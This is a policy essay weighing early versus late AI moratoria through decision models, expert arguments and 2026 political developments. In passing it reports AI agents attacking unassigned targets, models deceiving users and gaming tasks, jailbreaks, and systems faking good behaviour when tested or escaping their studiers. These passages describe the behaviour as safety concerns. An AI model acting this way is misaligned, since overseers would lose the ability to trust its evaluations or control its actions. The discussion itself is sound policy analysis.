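The government has already held back some models. The blogger Vonk (2026) recalls in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that it pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. People discussing Grace's argument that summer also mentioned export controls on Mythos, another Anthropic model, and a government request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6. One thought a pause had already begun and predicted that it would do nothing useful for safety. Others pointed out that holding back a release doesn't stop a company from developing the next model, and makes it harder for outsiders to examine the current one.

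The intervention seems to have continued past the summer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before each release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This is some of the best evidence for Grace's account, because officials kept intervening after the first time. But they were controlling releases, which is much easier than stopping training worldwide.

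AI companies have also changed their position. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and eventually seek coordination with authoritarian governments, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI said it would push for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that "pacing" doesn't mean stopping, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Even the companies in favour of slowing are asking for something much milder than a moratorium.

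The United States and China, which would have to lead a moratorium, were not interested. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) describes both presidents as cool or even hostile to the idea shortly before they met in September. Trump attributed concerns about AI to "negative forces", according to *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* (Hürriyet Daily News). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a serious incident.

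Congress has moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. By early December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let regulators limit how fast a company's models improve, and in effect ban fully automated AI research. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

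A weak law might also use up support. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that passing the bill could prevent stronger rules later. If that is right, politicians who want to save support for the 2040s should worry about ineffective laws as well as early ones.

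### What became of the 2023 call

Bostrom also worries about unheeded calls for a pause. He thinks that if no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warning. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 is a fair test of this, since no lab paused and no catastrophe followed.

Official interest declined for a while. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The public didn't lose interest in the same way. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025. A YouGov poll in July 2023 found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. That is close to the AP-NORC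 result three years later, though the questions differed.

The Future of Life Institute still had respectable allies in September 2026, when it joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking the Senate for binding safety standards. Several of the people it had tried to persuade now also wanted a slowdown. Elon Musk, who signed the letter and then founded an AI company, backed Amodei's proposal, as did Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

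However, they didn't say the letter had been right. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei calls the letter premature in his essay because the models of 2023 couldn't act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He changed his mind after AI began helping to build its successors and a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. This new evidence seems to have persuaded him, rather than the letter, but the letter evidently hadn't made it too embarrassing for him to agree later.

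This is mildly reassuring, but an early moratorium would require people to be patient for much longer. Only about three and a half years passed between the letter and the alarm of 2026. If the danger were due in 2045, the wait would be 22 years. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and critics of environmental forecasts were still citing his prediction half a century later. The public also gave up nothing because of the letter, so we can't tell from its history how people would react to a real pause that seemed unnecessary.

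### How much the chance of a later stop has to change

If dangerous AI is due in 2045, most of the safety value of an early moratorium depends on whether it makes a stop in the 2040s more likely. Let q be the chance that governments would stop in time without an early moratorium. If they begin one in 2027 with no end date, the chance that a stop is in force when it is needed becomes

s + (1 − s) × a,

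where s is the chance that the moratorium lasts until 2045 and a is the chance that governments stop again if it doesn't. Bostrom's worry is that a will be lower than q, and Grace's hope is that it will be higher.

The table shows how many percentage points an early moratorium adds to q when q is 30%. The first row uses a 5% yearly chance of collapse, and the second uses 10%. In the last row, the freeze has a fixed end date before 2045.

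| Chance it lasts until 2045 (s) | Support falls (a = 10%) | No change (a = 30%) | Support grows (a = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +16 | +28 | +40 |
| 15% | −6.5 | +10.5 | +27.5 |
| 0% | −20 | 0 | +20 |

If the moratorium has a 40% chance of lasting, it makes a timely stop more likely even if its collapse would destroy all support for another. If it is fragile or temporary, whether it helps or harms depends on whether Bostrom or Grace is right. These numbers are somewhat optimistic, because a freeze that slows research also delays the danger past 2045, so the agreement has to last longer.

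By the value-of-life standard used earlier, a freeze that costs one year of output has to lower everyone's risk of dying by about 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a cheap one by about 0.2 points. To achieve this by making a later stop more likely, the freeze has to raise the chance of that stop by the required reduction divided by the risk that a timely stop would remove.

| Risk of death that a timely stop removes | Increase needed, cheap freeze | Increase needed, freeze costing a year of output |
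|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 points | 45 points |
| 5 points | 4 points | 18 points |
| 10 points | 2 points | 9 points |
| 20 points | 1 point | 4.5 points |

Someone who thinks a stop in the 2040s would reduce risk by ten percentage points needs the early moratorium to raise the chance of that stop from 30% to 39%. Most of the combinations in the first table produce an increase that large. If the stop would reduce risk by only two points, the chance would have to rise to 75%, and none of the combinations raises it that far.

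Delay also means that people go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. Carlsmith uses rough figures of 0.75% a year for an individual's risk of death and 0.1% a year for the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends civilisation's prospects. If an early moratorium delays transformative AI from 2045 to 2061, these risks come to about 11% and 1.6% over the 16 years. If a timely stop would reduce AI risk by ten percentage points, the moratorium would have to raise the chance of such a stop by 16 points to offset the added risk of catastrophe alone. Offsetting the individual risk of death would take an increase of more than 100 points, which is impossible, so on that measure the delay would have to make AI safer in some other way.

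Governments may also be able to make a later stop more likely without pausing AI development first. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", which means preparing to restrain AI but doing so only if the evidence calls for it. Governments could register chips, train inspectors and negotiate the terms of a halt in advance. This would provide most of the machinery Grace wants, but it would not prove that governments can stop. If these preparations raised the chance of a timely stop from 30% to 40%, an early moratorium that cost a year of output would have to raise it to 49% to be the better choice, again assuming that the later stop reduces risk by ten percentage points.

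## Whether a delay buys more safety early or late

A year of delay is worthwhile if the safety research done that year reduces the risk from AI by more than the delay increases other risks. Both amounts can change over time, so a year of delay in 2044 may be worth much more or much less than one in 2027.

### The best time to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average as long as

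(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which means a risk of extinction below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

People could also wait for AI to become safer, and Bostrom's timing model adds that option. Let m be the yearly background risk, p the risk of extinction if superintelligence were launched today, and r the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. After a wait of t years:

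AI risk: P = p × e^(−rt)

chance of surviving the wait: e^(−mt)

chance of a good outcome: e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

Waiting one more year costs a fraction m of the chance of a good outcome. In return, AI risk falls by about rP, which raises the chance of a safe launch by a fraction rP / (1 − P). Waiting therefore pays as long as

rP / (1 − P) > m, or equivalently P > m / (m + r).

The best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to m / (m + r). This rule is slightly simpler than Bostrom's formula because it assumes that life after a successful launch is so valuable that the years before it hardly count. With his numbers, the two give nearly the same answer.

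Suppose that launching today would carry a 20% risk of extinction. The best wait is then:

| Yearly background risk (m) | Whose risk it is | AI risk at which to launch, r = 5% | Best wait, r = 5% | Best wait, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | People alive now, on Bostrom's estimate | 33% | None | None |
| 0.75% | People alive now, on Carlsmith's estimate | 13% | 8.5 years | None |
| 0.1% | Civilisation, including future generations | 2% | 46 years | 79 years |

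Bostrom gets an annual risk of death of 2.5%, or 1 in 40, by assuming that the risk is constant and that people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, and gets 0.75% by dividing about 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day supports Carlsmith's figure, since it comes to 62 million a year. The estimates differ because most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. Carlsmith's figure is about right for a delay of a few years but too low for one of several decades, because the people alive today would grow older.

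The 0.1% annual risk of catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics amounts to about 10% over a century, which Carlsmith rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 6%. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought extinction or social collapse within a hundred years was more likely than not without AI. Spread evenly, a 50% risk over a century is about 0.7% a year, which would shorten the best wait from 46 years to about ten. However, he expects these dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so the first decades of a delay would add less risk than that.

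The exact length of the wait often matters less than it appears to from the table. With r at 5% and background risk at 0.75%, waiting 8.5 years raises the chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 81.6%. Waiting twenty years leaves it at 79.7%, so for people alive now, a delay of that length is almost as good as no delay. With background risk at 0.1%, the best wait of 46 years raises the chance to 94%, but the first ten years provide about half of that gain.

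The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderately fast. With background risk at 0.75%, waiting isn't worthwhile if AI risk falls by 1% a year, because the wait achieves so little. The best wait is about ten and a half years if AI risk falls by 10% a year, but only about five if it falls by 50%, because the safety work is soon done. Bostrom also finds that long waits are worthwhile only when AI starts out very risky and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. Nobody has measured r, the rate at which AI risk falls, and it isn't clear how anyone could.

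If dangerous AI doesn't arrive until 2045, researchers have 18 years to work on safety without a freeze. If their work reduces the risk by 5% a year, a 20% risk would fall to 8.1% by then. That is below 13%, the level at which launching would be best for people alive now. Someone using the 0.1% figure would still want to wait about another 28 years.

### Deaths during the delay

If a freeze delays transformative AI from 2045 to 2061, as in the slower overhang calculation, about a billion people will die in those 16 years at the current rate, equal to about an eighth of today's population. Deaths between 2027 and 2045 don't count against an early moratorium, because they would have happened anyway. If the freeze leaked so badly that transformative AI still arrived in 2047, about 120 million people would die during the delay.

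These figures are upper limits on the deaths the delay would cause, because a safe superintelligence wouldn't prevent every death from the day of its launch and new treatments would take time to reach everyone. Carlsmith also thinks the years just after safe superintelligence arrives could still be dangerous.

Old and ill people have the most to lose from a delay, while healthy young people can wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours launching superintelligence sooner. People who care less about the distant future should often wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait in his basic model from about 9 years to 15. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can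 favour an earlier launch, since impatient people also want the better life sooner.

Medical progress could greatly reduce the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years. He thinks such advances are more plausible if advanced AI is several decades away, so they count in favour of a long delay when the moratorium starts early. A training freeze might slow medical progress somewhat, although MIRI's draft would exempt specialised medical systems.

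Background risk could also rise. Carlsmith worries that defences will not improve as fast as AI makes biological weapons easier to develop, and he counts this as a reason to pause earlier if governments pause at all.

### A burst of progress at the end

The calculations so far assume that safety work is equally productive whenever it happens. Bostrom doubts this, because researchers who work before a dangerous system exists have to guess what it will be like. His second model has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Phase 2 is any further pause before they release it widely.

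At the start of Phase 2, researchers can study the real system, test safeguards on it and use it to help with their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". In the model, progress is very fast for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years before becoming very slow.

Some made-up rates illustrate the effect. Suppose AI risk is 20% when the system first exists. Researchers cut it by 39% in the first three months and by another 39% over the following year, which brings it down to 7.4%. After that it falls by 5% a year for five years, and then by 1% a year. With background risk at 2.5% or 0.75%, the best pause lasts 15 months, until the fast progress ends. With background risk at 0.1%, it lasts a little over six years, compared with 46 years in the simple model. At a steady 5% a year,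 researchers would need twenty years to cut the risk as much as they do here in 15 months.

Using his own rates, Bostrom finds that the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If governments could also choose how long Phase 1 lasts, shortening it would be best in many of his scenarios, because the productive period would start sooner. In one case where AGI would normally be five years away, the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start. He summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An early moratorium would instead lengthen Phase 1.

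This conclusion depends heavily on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes rather than derives from evidence. Engineers plausibly learn more from a real machine than from a guess about one, but a dangerous system might be hard to study, particularly if it could deceive the people studying it or escape from them.

Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe. He gives equal weight to seven starting risks between 1% and 99%, and adds a safety test each time research has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Developers do best to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing, and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. The tests can pick out a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also work only if the system doesn't fake good behavior when it knows it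 is being tested, and such faking is one of the main things supporters of a total stop fear.

### Future generations and consent

Carlsmith accepts much of the logic but thinks leaving out future people is a serious moral omission. He also doubts that the model describes what living people want, since it implies that they would organise their lives around surviving until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone does.

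He estimates that a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore expects that a wise, well-coordinated civilisation would slow down for years before building superintelligence.

Carlsmith also criticises supporters of a pause who would keep it in place over a risk of 1% or less, or until there was something like a proof of safety. The simplified rule supports him. Even with background risk at only 0.1%, waiting stops being worthwhile once AI risk falls to 2% if research reduces that risk by 5% a year, or to 9% if research reduces it by 1% a year.

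The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), is much angrier about Bostrom's paper. He thinks its restriction to people alive now lets Bostrom argue for haste and then deny recommending it. He also thinks Bostrom misjudges those people, and doubts that most of them, if asked, would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

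Häggström's other objection is about consent, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. He thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, may be too much to ask.

Bostrom does state the restriction openly, leave future generations to later work and say that his results don't support any particular policy on their own. Häggström's point about preferences still seems right. A person who would refuse a gamble on a very long life isn't necessarily making a mistake, and Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion, which lengthens the best waits only moderately, may not capture that refusal. A moratorium has a consent problem too, because it would be imposed on people who might die waiting for treatments they wanted.

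### What researchers can learn from frozen models

How much a freeze helps depends on what safety researchers can do while it lasts. Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would damage their work. Engineers make complicated systems safe by trying them, finding faults and fixing them. Under a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so researchers had little left to learn from it.

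Her main evidence is the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and so worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She thinks this produced very little of use and several misleading ideas, and notes that MIRI itself has called its efforts from that period a failure. She expects something similar during a pause, when plausible but false theories would survive because nobody could test them.

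Some of her critics thought she was too harsh. According to *Pause For Thought*, one of them argued that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. The comparison with the years before 2020 is also weaker now than in 2023, because researchers under a freeze beginning in 2027 would have models that can do long technical tasks and sometimes deceive their users.

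Researchers could work on the problems in those models for years without training anything larger. Scher and colleagues point out that people can still trick frontier models into giving answers their developers tried to block. Some models also give deceptive answers, or score well on a task without doing what the developers wanted. But because MIRI's treaty would limit monitored training runs to approved methods, a new safety technique might need official permission first, which is another delay that Belrose predicted.

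MIRI replies to the deeper objection by arguing that the hardest problems will probably appear only in very capable systems, when humanity couldn't recover from a failure. This largely concedes that researchers can't learn everything they need to know from frozen models. The disagreement is about whether anyone can safely learn the rest by studying more capable models. Belrose thinks that if progress is gradual, developers can use each generation to help align the next. Scher and colleagues consider relying on such help a gamble.

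They suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had spent years solving related problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. Researchers could build that record on frozen models, but they would still have to infer that their methods would work on something much more capable. They would have to extrapolate less if the frozen models were already close to dangerous. In an early moratorium, the models would be nearly two decades of normal progress from that point, so research on them would probably be least informative.

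Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who support a halt, would instead use the time to make people more intelligent and then have them solve alignment. Carlsmith, who describes their proposal, expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains, because scientists would have to develop the technique, create the people and wait for them to do the research. Running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer might eventually be faster, but by one estimate he cites, fewer than 500 people work directly on it. An early freeze would give these slow plans more time, though scientists would have 18 years to pursue them without a freeze if dangerous AI weren't due until 2045.

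Carlsmith would rather use AI to do most of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A freeze would then have to leave safety researchers with capable models and plenty of chips to run them, which would make it harder to stop others from using the same models to improve algorithms.

The value of an early moratorium depends on how much freezing models slows safety work. In the earlier example, AI risk is 20% in 2027 and falls by 5% a year without a freeze, reaching 8.1% in 2045. Suppose a freeze from 2027 to 2047 delays dangerous AI until 2061, and safety work returns to its normal pace when the freeze ends.

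| Yearly fall in AI risk during the freeze | AI risk in 2061 | Change from 8.1%, in points | Change in the chance of a good outcome, after background risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% | −4.5 | +3.0 |
| 2.5% | 6.0% | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| 1% | 8.1% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0% | 9.9% | +1.8 | −3.2 |

If freezing models halves the pace of safety work, the early moratorium is barely worthwhile, even for someone who cares only about civilisation's long-term survival. If the freeze stops safety work completely, AI is more dangerous when it arrives than it would have been without a freeze, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the freeze. These figures leave out the economic cost and any extra safety work that a freeze might prompt. Governments that had just agreed to stop AI development would probably spend more on safety research, and researchers who could no longer build larger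 models might move into it.

### MIRI's case against waiting

If safety work is most productive shortly before transformative AI arrives, governments might do better to let AI develop and pause later. Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on a later pause.

They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability, so a government that planned to stop just before that point could easily miss it. They would therefore set conservative limits now. This is a good reason to stop well before the expected danger, but it doesn't determine how long before. Someone who thought a forecast might be wrong by five years could still wait until 2040 to stop a danger expected in 2045. Stopping in 2027 would be justified only if there were a reasonable chance of the danger arriving much earlier than 2045, and current forecasts do include that chance.

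Scher and colleagues also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments have to control how people run it and can't be sure of recalling every copy. Models that can do AI research pose the same problem, so some of the benefit of stopping early has probably been lost already, though stopping now would still prevent people from training models that are better at it.

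Their remaining argument is that every year without an agreement adds chips that inspectors will later have to find. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that there were probably no large secret government AI facilities, but that governments might build some as they realised what superintelligence could do for them. The supply-chain bottlenecks that make chips easy to control could also ease.

The hardware argument applies to a late danger at least as strongly as to an early one, since there would be far more chips in far more places by 2045. But governments could address much of the hardware problem by tracking chips, without stopping anyone from training models. The argument about trained models is harder to answer, because a late pause is most useful for safety research when a dangerous system exists or nearly does. A government that waited until then would have to guard the weights, control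 every use of the system and still let researchers study it.

### Four ways to use the time

Governments could stop now, pause late, prepare the means to stop, or let AI improve slowly under a rising limit.

In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander calls the late pause a "surgical pause". Developers would stop just before building dangerous AI, when safety researchers would have the best models to work with. If the leading country was two years ahead of its nearest rival, it could pause for slightly less than two years and stay ahead. But Alexander warns that nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement, perhaps one in which the United States and China both suspended large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

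People have also used this idea to argue against slowing down at all. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists it among the reasons people gave for thinking faster progress might be safer.

Carlsmith calls preparing the means to stop "building the brakes". Even people who want a halt see value in this preparation. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world needs the ability to make, verify and enforce agreements to stop pushing the frontier, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He called this an off-switch, and said that building one wouldn't mean shutting down all AI development. Scher and colleagues also propose a staged version of their treaty, which would start with openness between governments and measures to build trust, then add more burdensome restrictions as political support grew. They note that past arms control agreements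 developed similarly.

Under Plan A, the slow course, the AI Futures Project would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries involved would also leave their data centres open to attack by one another, so that none could safely break the deal. Companies would disclose "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios. This disclosure means rival countries don't have to trust a shared regulator with their secrets, but it also gives every new algorithm to anyone with hidden chips. Even at the slower pace, life would change very quickly. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo discusses an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

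The numbers already used allow a rough comparison. AI risk is 20% in 2027 and normally falls by 5% a year. A twenty-year freeze halves that rate while it lasts, and delays a danger due in 2029, 2035 or 2045 until 2047, 2051 or 2061, respectively. A late pause lasts 15 months and produces the windfall described earlier. Slow scaling adds ten years to the last stage of development, during which researchers work with steadily better models and AI risk falls by 10% a year. The table shows the AI risk that would remain when developers launched.

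| Course, if it goes to plan | Danger due in 2029 | Danger due in 2035 | Danger due in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| Stop in 2027 for twenty years | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| Late pause of 15 months | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Slow scaling for ten years | 7% | 5% | 3% |

The late pause does well here because the table assumes that it happens in time and that the windfall is real. To be as good on average as a freeze that was certain to last, a late pause would need about a 52% chance of happening in time if the danger were due in 2029, and about 41% if it were due in 2035 or 2045. Preparation doesn't have its own row because it works by raising that chance. If it raised the chance from 30% to 40%, as in the earlier example, a late pause would roughly match the freeze for the two later dates, at a small fraction of the cost. A twenty-year freeze isn't certain to last either,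 and with a 5% risk of collapse each year, it would probably fail before the end.

**If the danger comes in 2029**, the case for stopping now is strongest. The 12% in the table is probably too pessimistic, because the frozen models would be only two years behind the dangerous ones and researchers could learn a lot from them. If safety work kept its normal pace during the freeze, the remaining risk would be about 7%, the same as with a late pause, and nobody would have to recognise the right moment to stop. There would be little time to develop security features for chips. A late pause would begin at most a year or two after an immediate stop. Slow scaling could also work, but governments would have to agree on it before 2029, the year they reach a deal under Plan A.

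**If the danger comes in 2035**, governments have eight years, which is enough to register chips, train inspectors and test the system on a small scale. A freeze from 2027 would probably still reduce the risk, but it would give up years of better models before it blocked anything dangerous. Slow scaling looks better if officials would fail to act on a warning, because its limit would already be in place. Otherwise, preparing first and pausing late looks better, since slow scaling would take nearly nine years longer to reach the same level of safety in this calculation, and background risk would continue throughout.

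**If the danger comes in 2045**, stopping now adds about two percentage points of safety but requires a long and expensive freeze. Slow scaling becomes cheap, because a rising limit on capability has little effect while AI is improving more slowly than the limit allows. Preparation also costs little, but governments would have to maintain the registers and inspectors for 18 years without using them to stop anything. Better algorithms would also make restricting chips a less effective way to control AI, so controls designed in 2027 might not work in 2045 unless somebody kept redesigning them.

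A government that chose to prepare would also have to decide in advance what evidence would trigger a halt. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, a government that adopted that criterion today might have to call a halt almost immediately.
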